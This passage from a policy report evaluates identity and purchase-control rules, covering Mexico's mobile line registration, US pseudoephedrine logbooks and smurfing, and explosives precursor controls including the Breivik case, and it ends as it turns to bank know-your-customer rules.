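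Straw buyers remain the obvious weakness. One person can link up to ten lines, so a gang that wanted 17 phones for a kidnapping would need only two people willing to register them. Company lines are another gap, because the record does not identify the employee who carries the phone. Although the guidelines distinguish the holder of a line from its user, for a company the operator records only the firm's name, tax number and phone number, and the result of checking its legal representative's identity, according to Dieguez and Rodarte in *Vinculación y registro de líneas telefónicas móviles en México*.

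### Who has registered so far

By 13 May 2026, about seven weeks before the June deadline, the companies had linked 48 million of 144.6 million lines (33%), according to El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026). More than half were still unregistered days before the deadline, and the CRT extended it after operators raised concerns (Telecompaper's *Mexico's CRT confirms extension of mobile line registration deadline*). It staggered the new deadlines by the last digit of the phone number, from 15 August for numbers ending in 0 to 31 December for those ending in 9.

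The number of linked lines reached 68 million in late July, according to Vanguardia's *Sheinbaum defiende el registro de líneas de teléfono celular* (2026). On 5 December it was 107,828,727, or 89.9% of the target, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026).

The target leaves out 25 million lines that the CRT considers unused. Many were free chips that nobody activated, and others were single-use chips that visitors bought or that came with promotions, according to Saldaña's *Más de 4.5 millones de líneas con terminación "2" quedan sin servicio* (2026). This is plausible, but the 25 million looks like an allowance rather than a count. For numbers ending in 2, the CRT started with 13,986,194 lines and expected 11,486,194 to register, a difference of exactly 2.5 million. It also expected about 2.5 million of the numbers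 ending in 0 to stay inactive, according to La Verdad's *CRT prevé desconectar 2.5 millones de líneas* (2026).

Compliance is about 75% if all 144.6 million lines are counted, but that total dates from the third quarter of 2025. A consultancy, The Competitive Intelligence Unit, counted 153.1 million lines a year later, according to Pulso San Luis' *Suman más de 100 millones de líneas registradas* (2026), which would lower compliance to 70%. The highest of these rates depends on the allowance for unused lines being right, since every working phone wrongly classed as unused inflates the rate.

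The CRT also breaks down its suspension figures by the last digit of the phone number. On 19 September, four days after the deadline for numbers ending in 2, about 4.5 million of those lines had no service. In early December, more than 2.1 million numbers ending in 7 were still unlinked, according to unomasuno's *Más de 2 millones de líneas celulares terminadas en 7* (2026).

About 12 million lines in the CRT's target were still unlinked nationwide on 5 December, but owners of numbers ending in 8 or 9 had not yet reached their deadlines. If the allowance for unused lines is right, fewer than about 12 million lines in use were without service.

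Owners restored 1.2 million lines ending in 2 and another 1.2 million ending in 6 within about a week of losing service, along with 424,429 ending in 5, according to El Imparcial's *La CRT reporta que 9.4 millones de líneas telefónicas terminadas en 5* (2026). People evidently needed these lines, which total at least 2.8 million across three of the ten final digits. A suspended phone can still reach emergency numbers and receive earthquake alerts, but it cannot make ordinary calls or use mobile data.

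### Whether extortion has fallen

President Claudia Sheinbaum defended the suspensions in August by saying that more than 80% of extortion threats come by phone, according to El Sur Acapulco's *Defienden suspensión de líneas; 80% de extorsiones son telefónicas* (2026). This supports targeting phones, but it does not show how many extortions took place before or after January, and the CRT's progress reports give only the number of lines.

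A national figure for 2026 could not yet show much about the rule's effect. Two-thirds of lines were still unlinked in May, companies began cutting them off only in mid-August, and numbers ending in 9 have until the end of the year. An extortionist with an old anonymous SIM card could have kept using it for most of 2026. Next year's totals will be more informative, but they will have the same problem as the 40% figure, since the rule covers the whole country.

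The staggered deadlines allow a better comparison. The last digit of a phone number is unrelated to whether its owner is a criminal, so numbers ending in 0 and numbers ending in 9 should account for similar shares of extortion calls until the companies start cutting off unregistered lines ending in 0. If extortionists rely on unregistered lines, extortion calls from numbers ending in 0 should then fall relative to those from numbers ending in 9. This is a difference-in-differences comparison with close to random assignment, and the police could make it wherever victims' complaints include the caller's number.

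The comparison would not show how many extortions the rule prevented. A caller who loses one old SIM card may switch to another with a later deadline, which would exaggerate the effect, just as arsonists moving from North to South would. But if calls from numbers ending in 0 did not fall at all, that would be strong evidence that extortionists were already using lines registered to other people, or were calling from abroad or over the internet. José Flores of R3D predicts this kind of displacement, including a black market in SIM cards on social media, more phone theft and more identity fraud. The comparison has to use calls made before 31 December, because after that date the deadline will have passed for every group of numbers.

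## Purchase logs for cold medicine in the United States

The American rules on cold medicine are easier to judge than Mexico's phone registers because states introduced them at different times between 2004 and 2006, and police were already counting the drug labs legislators wanted to shut down. Many states later linked stores' purchase logs so that a computer could refuse a sale at the counter.

### How a decongestant became a controlled purchase

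Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines such as Sudafed, is also the main ingredient in the methamphetamine that small American labs make. Congress first regulated chemical suppliers, with a 1988 law that covered pseudoephedrine and its close relative ephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets. Later laws covered some tablets but exempted the blister packs on store shelves. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how producers moved to whatever source remained unregulated after each law. By the early 2000s, many were buying cold medicine at ordinary stores.

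Police reported 18,131 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2002, 21,817 in 2003 and 24,155 in 2004, according to GAO. An incident can be a working lab, a dumpsite, or a cache of chemicals or glassware. Oklahoma passed the first state law on retail sales in 2004, and more than 30 states had followed by November 2005. Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which took effect in two stages during 2006.

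Legislators passed these laws in response to a years-long rise in the number of labs that police found, not a single explosion or death. A rise that long is less likely to be bad luck than one year of 30 fires in North. But legislators still acted at the peak, and the number of labs found had begun to fall early in 2004, before the states' laws took effect.

From April 2006, the federal act limited each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month. From September, stores also had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, ask for photo ID and keep a logbook. The customer wrote their name, address and the time of sale in the book and signed it. The seller added the product and quantity, and checked the name against the ID. The act allowed paper logbooks and did not make stores share their entries, so a customer who had bought 9 grams at one pharmacy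 could buy more at another.

### Fewer labs but no shortage of methamphetamine

Early results looked excellent. In 2005 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that methamphetamine lab seizures had fallen by 51% in the year after Oklahoma's law and by about 42% in the first four months of Oregon's. Nationally, lab incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007.

Dobkin and colleagues used difference-in-differences on monthly figures to separate the laws' effect from the general decline. They recorded when each of 35 states first restricted sales and used the date of the federal act for the rest. The comparison was possible because in most months of 2004 and 2005 some states had a rule and others did not. The researchers also allowed each state its own long-run trend. In the year before a state's law took effect, its lab count did not diverge from the others', which supports the parallel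 trends assumption.

A typical state had been finding about 14 labs a month, and its law cut that by about five, or 36%. This effect is large, but it is only half of the national fall. The number of labs that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated fall for larger labs was 22%, which could be due to chance. Weighting labs by their capacity, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production within a state fell by about 25%.

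The laws may also have made each remaining lab easier to find, because some officers visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. If half the labs had closed and the rest had become 10% easier to find, the number of labs found would have fallen by only 45%. The true reduction in labs could therefore be larger than 36%.

The laws seem to have had little effect on drug users. Methamphetamine cost about $49 a gram before the laws. Estimates of the change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the version of the model, and none was clearly different from zero. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Dobkin and colleagues also found no detectable change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, or in arrests for selling or possessing the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine.

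The likely reason is imports. DEA estimated that in 2004 labs with a capacity below ten pounds supplied 35% of American consumption, and that 53% came across the southwestern border. Cutting a 35% share by a quarter removes about 9% of the national supply, which is a small gap for large producers to fill. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at that border rose by 19% and the number of labs seized in Mexico by 35%. Large American labs were disappearing too. Their number fell by 92% between 2001 and 2007, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US law spur Mexico's meth sales?*

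The size of the gap also limits what the drug tests can show. The workplace tests could rule out a fall in use of 10% or more, so they could easily have missed a fall of 9%. The steady price is better evidence that imports made up the loss.

Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimated this substitution directly, and Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) summarize their results in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* The sales rules more than doubled domestic producers' costs. The market share of imports then grew from about 60% to 75–85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest from it. This reduced the effect on prices by 62% to 83%. The final price increase is less clear. The review lists increases of 30% to 55% in its table but describes them as minimal in its text. The table's figures would contradict Dobkin and colleagues.

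The laws still did some good, because labs harm people who don't use the drug. According to GAO, police reported that labs affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, and that the average cleanup cost between $2,500 and $10,000. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with labs between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. On the fourth question, whether the final harm fell, the laws reduced fires, toxic waste and danger to children, at least for a few years, but drug use continued much as before.

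### Smurfing

Lab incidents rose again after 2007 and reached 15,314 in 2010, more than double the low point. Officials told GAO that incidents rose partly because producers had adopted a smaller-scale method that needed less pseudoephedrine. They also said producers had learned to get around the purchase limits by smurfing, which means spreading purchases across many buyers or stores.

An organizer recruited straw buyers, who usually used genuine ID, and pooled the boxes they bought. The recruits included elderly people, homeless people, college students and gang members. The incentive was strong because a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Some groups supplied a relative's lab, and others sold to brokers who supplied very large labs in California.

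Linking the logs was supposed to make the limits harder to evade. By the end of 2012, 19 states had systems that could stop a sale, and 17 of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the makers of pseudoephedrine products pay for. The clerk enters the customer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases in every participating state. If the new purchase would exceed the limit, the clerk sees an instruction to refuse the sale.

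In 2011, stores in the 11 states that used NPLEx completed about 15.5 million purchases, and the system blocked another 435,406. In the first seven months of 2012, when 17 states used it, there were 18.7 million purchases and 500,031 blocks. The system blocked fewer than 3% of attempts in each period. These blocks show that the limit was working on people who used one identity, but they don't show how much pseudoephedrine the system kept from labs. Some blocked customers were too young or had a past conviction for making methamphetamine, and others may have reached the limit while treating allergies. An organizer who was blocked could also send someone else.

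GAO examined the three states that had used electronic tracking longest.

| | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |
| United States | | 6,951 | 13,530 |

Lab incidents roughly doubled nationally and rose much faster in all three states. GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced them. The figures don't rule out some benefit, but they don't support the hope that linking the logs would solve the problem.

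False IDs were another weakness. In 2012 Tennessee police uncovered at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy 664 grams. They had bought the maximum on every ID, and the system had blocked one transaction. Eight people using their own IDs could legally have bought 648 grams in the same period, so the false IDs added almost nothing to the amount they could buy. The IDs probably served mainly to keep the buyers' real names out of the log.

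The logs helped with investigations. A Tennessee task force put an alert on someone it already suspected, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. In Iowa, once officers had a suspect, they used the logs to estimate how much pseudoephedrine he had diverted and which stores might have him on video. But as false IDs spread, prosecutors began asking for surveillance or eyewitnesses before bringing charges, which made each case more expensive.

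Blocking sales over the limit can also make it harder to catch buyers. Indiana and Tennessee previously recorded these sales without stopping them, so officers could look for people who had broken the law and use the violation to get a search warrant for a suspected lab. Once NPLEx refused those sales, the same people stayed within the limit, and officers had no violation to find.

### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

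Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. Unlike a photo ID check, a prescription requirement gives a doctor the chance to ask why the customer wants the drug. Methamphetamine lab incidents fell in both states, and local officials gave the rule much of the credit, but incidents also fell in most neighboring states.

| State | Years compared | Before | After | Change |
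|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oregon** | 2005 and 2011 | 232 | 11 | −95% |
| Washington | 2005 and 2011 | 547 | 33 | −94% |
| California | 2005 and 2011 | 510 | 122 | −76% |
| **Mississippi** | 2010 and 2011 | 937 | 321 | −66% |
| Louisiana | 2010 and 2011 | 218 | 70 | −68% |
| Arkansas | 2010 and 2011 | 824 | 308 | −63% |
| Alabama | 2010 and 2011 | 719 | 293 | −59% |
| Tennessee | 2010 and 2011 | 2,153 | 2,326 | +8% |

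GAO tried to isolate the effect of Oregon's prescription rule with a statistical model, described in an appendix to its report. The model compared Oregon with selected other states before and after 2006, adjusting for the number of police, drug arrests, distance from Mexico and other factors. GAO estimated that the rule cut the rate of incidents by more than 90%. Two studies published earlier in 2012, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Stomberg and Sharma, had found no significant effect.

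GAO attributed the difference to the choice of model and the date of the data. DEA had added more than 30,000 incidents to its database during 2012, and GAO used the newer version. The choice of comparison states probably matters more. Cunningham and colleagues compared Oregon with its neighbors month by month. They credited a 47% drop to Oregon's 2005 rule, which moved the medicine behind pharmacy counters, and found that few labs were left for the prescription rule to remove. GAO's comparison group included states in the Midwest and South, where labs returned after 2007. In the West, labs mostly did not return, whether or not a state required prescriptions.

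GAO's method also compares the average before the rule with the average after it. Oregon's incidents had already fallen from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005, so the method may credit the rule with some of that earlier decline, unless incidents in the comparison states fell just as fast. GAO then ran a second test using the synthetic control method, which compares Oregon with a weighted blend of other states. This test also indicated that the rule had reduced incidents, and it showed no similar reduction when GAO ran it as if Washington, Idaho or Nevada had adopted the rule. But the blend matched Oregon poorly before 2006, so GAO could not use it to measure the size of the effect. Since Washington's count fell almost as steeply as Oregon's, an effect of 90% is hard to believe.

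The evidence from Mississippi is stronger, though GAO had too little data to model it. Two studies in the review by Giommoni and colleagues found that lab seizures fell by 50% and 77%. Yearly counts are misleading because DEA ran out of money for cleaning up labs between February and October 2011, which gave police everywhere less reason to report them. Monthly counts are better because they include the seven months between the start of Mississippi's rule and the loss of funding. However, the study that found a 77% fall found no change in the price of methamphetamine.

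Prescription rules also led people to buy pseudoephedrine in other states. In less than a year, people with Oregon IDs made over 30,000 purchases in neighboring states, and people with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 over a somewhat longer period. Many of these buyers surely had colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace a lab's pseudoephedrine, it had come from another state. Arkansas responded in 2011 by requiring a prescription from most buyers without an Arkansas ID, and Alabama passed a similar law in 2012.

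### The supply shock of 1995

A decade before the logbooks, the government disrupted the methamphetamine market far more severely by targeting suppliers. *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, in Correctional News, reports that DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for traffickers over 18 months ending in 1995. That is about 180 million grams, roughly 160 times what NPLEx blocked in 2011 and about six times all the pseudoephedrine that stores in the 11 NPLEx states sold that year.

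*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured what followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions to drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but there was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

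The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within 18 months. Unlike the logbooks, which never did what their supporters had promised, the policy did so for about a year.

The cause of the shock is in some doubt. Dobkin and Nicosia credit the action against suppliers, but in August 1995 a new federal law also tightened control of ephedrine products and their distributors. Cunningham and his colleagues credit that law with roughly the same fall in hospital admissions. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, criticizes their studies for neglecting other explanations of sudden changes in the market. But both the action and the law mainly targeted suppliers, so the doubt has little effect on the contrast with retail logs.

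Controls on suppliers had an advantage over retail purchase logs. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a large industrial plant, so few companies do it, and officials can inspect their shipments. One dishonest distributor may supply hundreds of methamphetamine labs, and closing it cuts them all off without officials having to identify the people who run them. With retail logs, officials have to pick out a few methamphetamine producers from millions of people with colds, and each producer needs to buy only small amounts from many stores.

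Mexico followed a similar pattern. In March 2007 Mexican authorities acted against a company accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine and seized over $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, according to studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed. Six months later Mexico began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine. This had no measurable effect in either country, though the company's closure may have left little for the new rule to reduce.

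### Why some controls worked and others failed

Giommoni and colleagues searched for every quantitative study of rules on drug ingredients and found 26 that met their standards, covering 37 interventions. Most concerned methamphetamine, and a few concerned cocaine or heroin. They judged 14 of the 37 interventions effective.

| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
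| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

These numbers understate the gap, because several of the retail rules that were counted as effective reduced lab seizures but not the supply of the drug. On the other hand, researchers may have studied the two company closures because the market changed so much afterward. A team led by Cunningham produced many of the studies, so its methods affect much of the table.

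The successful interventions removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. The others failed for three main reasons. Some covered chemicals that producers were not using, and some targeted small producers when large ones supplied most of the market. In the remaining cases, producers found a new source. After Czech controls, for example, traffickers bought pseudoephedrine medicines and other ingredients in neighboring countries with looser rules. American logbooks failed for the second and third reasons, since they affected only small labs and imports replaced what those labs had made.

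Linking purchase logs has also had unclear results in Australia. Queensland began linking its pharmacies' pseudoephedrine records in 2005. Police found slightly fewer labs at first, then significantly more once 90% of pharmacies had joined. The increase could mean either better detection or more labs.

Methamphetamine markets usually recovered within two years, even after the most effective controls. By contrast, a 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine seems to have had an effect for at least seven years. Methamphetamine producers can switch ingredients and move their labs more easily than cocaine producers can. The review found no eligible study of an intervention later than 2010, and suppliers have since developed chemicals designed to fall outside the lists of controlled substances.

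### Methamphetamine supply now

Small American labs are now a minor part of the problem. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) treats Mexican cartels as the main threat. It calls their production and trafficking of synthetic drugs, "chiefly fentanyl and methamphetamine", a dire threat to public health, as quoted in The Intelligencer's *DEA* (2025). Mexico Daily Post's *Trump's land-based drug war intensifies at the border with Mexico* (2026) reports that the 2026 National Drug Strategy also names Mexico as a source country for methamphetamine.

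Methamphetamine has remained cheap and strong. Retail purity averaged above 90% through 2017, and the price of a pure gram had fallen by 17.6% since 2013, according to DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019). The drug was that pure before the 1995 shock. In July 2025 DEA warned of a surge in methamphetamine use (Barr and Levine, *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him*, 2025). Midgette and Reuter (2024) expect synthetic drugs to stay hard to control, partly because producers can choose among so many substitute ingredients.

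The logbooks may still be useful, because without them more people might be running labs at home. But little of the methamphetamine Americans use today is made from cold medicine bought in American stores.

### What the logs cost patients and stores

Nobody seems to have measured the full burden of these laws on stores and honest customers. Dobkin and colleagues noted the burden but left measuring it to future work. If showing ID and completing the log took two minutes per purchase, the 15.5 million purchases in the NPLEx states in 2011 took customers about 516,000 hours, and clerks spent much of that time with them. The limit also applies to the buyer, not the patient, so a parent with several allergic children has one allowance for all of them.

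Customers also give up some privacy. Police can search the linked logs for one person's purchases across many stores, or ask for an alert when that person next buys cold medicine. The companies that make the medicine pay for the system. They have a commercial reason to prefer it to a prescription requirement, which in Mississippi cut the number of packs people obtained from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011.

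It is hard to say how much that 74% drop hurt patients. Some probably went without, or paid for a doctor's appointment, which costs uninsured people most. Others could get a prescription over the phone. Few seem to have switched to phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers use as a substitute, since its sales fell by 4%. GAO thought that some of the packs no longer sold had probably been going to labs. The pharmacy boards in Oregon and Mississippi received few or no complaints, but nobody had surveyed patients there about how they were managing.

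## Controls on buying chemicals for explosives

Methamphetamine makers have to keep buying cold medicine, so a purchase log offers many chances to catch them, but someone planning a bombing may buy each ingredient only once. Most other customers for those ingredients are farmers, builders and hobbyists. The United States planned to register everyone who bought or sold one such chemical but never did. The European Union (EU) barred the public from buying the stronger versions of a longer list of chemicals and relied on sellers to report suspicious customers.

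### The American rule that never took effect

Ammonium nitrate is mainly a fertilizer, though manufacturers also use it in first-aid cold packs and mining explosives. It was the primary explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, according to the *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* page from CISA, the federal agency responsible for the proposed rule on ammonium nitrate sales. For the next 12 years industry and government relied on voluntary programs, such as Be Aware for America, which began in 1995. In late 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales.

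The department missed its 2008 deadline for a final rule and asked for public comments instead. It published a proposal on 3 August 2011. Bennie Thompson, a senior House Democrat, welcomed the proposal as "long-awaited" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Long-awaited Ammonium Nitrate Security Regulations Announced*, 2011).

Under the proposal, every buyer and seller would have applied for a registration number, and the government would have checked each applicant against its Terrorist Screening Database. Sellers would have had to refuse anyone without a number and a photo ID, unless that person was an authorized agent of a registered buyer. They would also have kept records of every sale for two years. The records could have helped police trace a buyer after an attack, but the screening would not have stopped a buyer whom the authorities had never noticed.

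Farmers and fertilizer companies objected mainly to the burden. MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011) mentions a concern that some farmers lacked the computers or skills to meet the reporting requirements. The Fertilizer Institute, which represents producers, importers and retailers, filed comments on how much information the rule would collect, according to Chemical Processing's *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011). Supporters had little to weigh against these objections because the department had put a dollar value on the rule's costs but not on its benefits, as the Mercatus Center's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* records.

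The case for regulating a single chemical then weakened. A US National Academies committee concluded in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) that controlling ammonium nitrate alone could not adequately reduce the threat, because bombers could use other ingredients. In June 2019 CISA published a national laboratory's technical assessment and took comments on it until September. In March 2025, nearly 30 years after the bombing, CISA still described the program as "proposed".

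The rule was more likely delayed because the pressure to finish it faded than because any single opponent blocked it. The National Academies committee noted that the country had not had another major vehicle bombing since the 1990s, while the cost to farmers and sellers would have started immediately.

### How the European rules work

The EU adopted an action plan against terrorism in April 2008 and restricted sales of ammonium nitrate in 2009. In September 2010 the European Commission proposed limits on another group of chemicals, and the proposal became Regulation 98/2013. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced it and has applied since 1 February 2021, according to NQA's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors*.

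The regulation sets a maximum concentration for some chemicals, and members of the general public may not buy, bring in, possess or use anything stronger. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* quotes the preamble's aim of finding a strength that still works for lawful purposes but is much less likely to be useful for making explosives. A shop can sell the weaker product to anyone without asking for a name.

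A member state may license private individuals to buy some of the stronger products. Under the 2010 proposal, a license could last three years at a time, and officials would refuse one if they had reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's integrity or need for the chemical. This check is much more demanding than showing a driver's license at a pharmacy counter.

Professional buyers don't need a license, so sellers must check them by asking for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use. Sellers must also report any suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours, even if the chemical is one that anyone may buy.

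The London bombers of July 2005 made their own explosives, which is what these rules are meant to prevent. The Madrid bombers of March 2004 used stolen commercial dynamite, so controls on ingredients would not have stopped them from getting it. Both attacks came before the 2008 action plan. The Oslo attack of July 2011 came ten months after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have helped it pass.

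The Oslo attack had a clearer effect in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies many of its rules. The EU's limits on ammonium nitrate were added to Norway's agreement with the EU three weeks before the attack, and the Norwegian regulation took effect in November 2011. In June 2012, a government working group proposed that buyers also show identification and that sellers keep track of transactions.

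### The warning before the Oslo attack

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo, then shot people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. The two attacks killed 77 people. He had made the bomb largely from fertilizer, which he bought in May 2011 after moving to a farm. The farm and his company, Breivik Geofarm, made the purchase look ordinary.

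The independent inquiry into the attacks, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), found that the security service, PST, had received his name seven months earlier. Customs authorities in about 70 countries were taking part in Global Shield, a project to monitor shipments of 14 chemicals that bombers might use. An adviser at Norway's customs directorate noticed that a Norwegian had imported one of these chemicals from a dealer in Poland. The adviser searched the register of foreign payments and found that 41 people had paid the same dealer that year.

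On 3 December 2010 the adviser sent PST the importer's details and the list of 41 names. Breivik had paid 121 kroner, about $20, the smallest sum on the list, and the register did not show what he had bought. Three days later the adviser forwarded the civil protection directorate's advice to tell the police about the trade. The postal service had also become worried about a growing number of small parcels of chemicals from Poland.

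PST looked up the importer, found nothing, and did not look up the other 41 people. One section declined the case because the section handled chemical exports, not imports. Managers discussed whether a case about legal goods deserved priority, and one waited for a decision from his superior. On 28 April 2011 they gave it to an officer who was about to be away for ten weeks and promised to start on it over the summer. Work on the case had not begun when the bomb exploded.

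### Whether a check could have stopped him

PST later searched the records that an officer could have searched in December 2010 and published the results in its *Evalueringsrapport* (2012). Of the 41 people on the list, 22 appeared in police registers and three had some earlier connection with explosives. Several looked more worrying than Breivik, who had permits for two rifles and, from the 1990s, a fine for graffiti and a conviction for drunk driving on a moped.

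A payment of over 15,000 kroner that Breivik's company made to another Polish firm in late December would have been a better clue, but the payment register did not show what it was for. Norwegian customs had no record of the goods because Breivik collected them in Sweden. PST concluded that it could not realistically have found him through the list.

The 22 July Commission (22. juli-kommisjonen), which unlike PST was not judging its own conduct, came close to the same conclusion. It strongly criticized the delay and thought that a more inventive search could have turned up much more, including a bulletproof vest and a helmet. Breivik also matched several of Global Shield's own risk indicators. For example, his company was new, and it was a farming business that received chemicals at a city apartment. But the commission found no grounds for saying that PST "could and should have averted the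 attacks", according to its *Introduction with conclusions*, an English version of its findings.

It was much more confident that securing the street outside the government offices could have prevented the bombing. The authorities had already decided to protect the site against car bombs but had not carried out that decision. A street barrier works regardless of who is driving or where the ingredients came from.

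The inquiry was cautious about PST, but a confidential American customs report on Global Shield suggested that better coordination between Norway's police and customs could have prevented the attacks, according to newsinenglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011). After the attacks, PST decided to contact 139 people who had dealt with the same kinds of suppliers, and 12 of them caused concern. Police arrested one, who had been on the December list, on suspicion of buying chemicals for explosives.

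An identity requirement would probably have made no difference in Breivik's case. He paid under his own name, which is how it got on the list, and he named his company after himself. PST had no file on him, so he would presumably have passed a check against a list of suspects like the one the Americans proposed. The limits Norway introduced after the attack allow farmers to buy the fertilizer, and he had a farm. He had even passed a stricter test than any of these to get a gun permit, which Norwegian police grant only to people who show a need for a weapon and whom they consider sober and reliable.

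The best remaining chance of detecting Breivik was that a seller would find him odd. PST thought that if it had asked fertilizer dealers to report unusual customers, one might well have reported his purchase in May 2011. A local officer might then have visited the farm while he was making the bomb. But PST also called this sequence unrealistic, because so many steps had to go right. It had not examined whether the dealer had any reason for suspicion.

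In Australia, a chemist reported private customers who wanted very large quantities, and the tip helped police uncover a terrorist network, according to 22. juli-kommisjonen. The commission also describes a pharmacy in Norway that took the name and telephone number of a man who ordered a chemical for a bomb plot. Nobody there thought of calling the police, but PST was already watching him and had the contents of the bottle replaced with a harmless liquid. Identifying the customer did no good because the pharmacy's staff did not know what the purchase might mean.

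The 24-hour deadline in the current EU regulation would not have solved PST's problem either, because it applies to sellers, not to the officials who receive their reports. In Norway the security service had the information for almost five months before anyone took charge of it. PST told the inquiry that it did not want to be the office receiving every report of a suspicious purchase.

The inquiry thought that stricter controls on chemicals would not intrude disproportionately on anyone's private life. PST disagreed, pointing out that monitoring purchases would mean keeping records for long periods on many people, most of whom had bought legal goods. The inquiry's view is easier to accept for a license that a few hobbyists need than for controls on fertilizer, which farmers buy in huge quantities every year.

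### Evidence on effect

The National Academies committee compared four ways of controlling retail sales: a ban, a license, a registry in which buyers show identification and sign, and voluntary measures such as training shop staff. It found that none was clearly best. Stricter options would do more to keep chemicals from attackers, but they would also cost more in lost sales and make attackers more likely to switch to other materials or methods.

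European countries had by then tried bans, licenses and registries under the 2013 regulation. The committee reported preliminary evidence that these measures had reduced the amount of the chemicals on the market and helped authorities investigate suspicious incidents, with some harm to industry and users. A smaller supply does not necessarily mean fewer attacks, however, because attackers need very little of what remains. Helping investigators is more directly relevant to stopping attacks, but the committee did not estimate how many attacks either effect had prevented.

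The committee had good reason to expect that attackers would respond to controls by switching to other materials or weapons. When the authorities in Northern Ireland controlled individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and kept causing as much damage. In the United States, most explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, which controls on ingredients do not cover. Attackers can also use knives, guns or vehicles. The committee therefore recommended controlling several chemicals together and paying particular attention to online sales, where the seller never meets the customer.

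### Evaluating rules against rare attacks

A rule that worked well would be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing. Suppose large bombings happen at random in a country, once every ten years on average. About 37% of decades would pass without a bombing if the government did nothing, compared with 61% if a new rule halved the risk. A quiet decade after the rule is therefore weak evidence that it worked. The country would need about 30 years without a bombing before luck became an unlikely explanation, and by then the methods of attack would have changed.

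The United States did not begin registering buyers of these chemicals in 1996, yet it went the next two decades without a major vehicle bombing. If it had begun registering them, officials could have wrongly cited those decades as proof that the rule worked.

Governments can count reports of suspicious purchases instead, but the number may rise because there are more plots, because shop staff are better trained, or because nervous sellers report everyone. PST's later work on the 139 people led to one useful arrest, but nobody can say whether that person would have attacked anyone.

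US agencies often fall back on break-even analysis, calculating how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to repay its cost. If a rule cost $50 million a year and a bombing did $1 billion of damage, the rule would have to prevent one bombing every 20 years. Officials can't tell from the record of attacks whether a rule would prevent that many. The National Academies committee wanted the department to go beyond this analysis and learn from countries that already had controls. Since European countries chose different controls under the 2013 regulation, researchers could compare what plotters did in each country, including plotters whom police caught before an attack.

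Compliance is much easier to measure. Some European authorities send inspectors into shops posing as customers to check whether staff follow the rules. A few hundred visits can show how often shops would sell a restricted chemical to someone without a license, and officials can repeat them every year without waiting for an attack.

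## Bank customer identification after 11 September 2001

In 2001, American banks already had to report suspicious customers, much as sellers of explosive ingredients in Europe must today. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress also required banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Together these duties are the best-known example of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a firm to identify its customers, verify who they are and monitor them. The US Commerce Department later proposed similar identification requirements for cloud computing.

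### What banks had to do before 2001

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to report certain transactions. Since 1972 banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000, and since 1987 they have had to add up the smaller transactions a customer makes in one day. By 2001 they also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a customer's conduct suggested a crime.

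The system targeted drug money. Traffickers earn large amounts of cash and need to turn it into something easier to spend and harder to trace. Bank staff know what a customer's ordinary business looks like, so they are well placed to notice unusual transactions.

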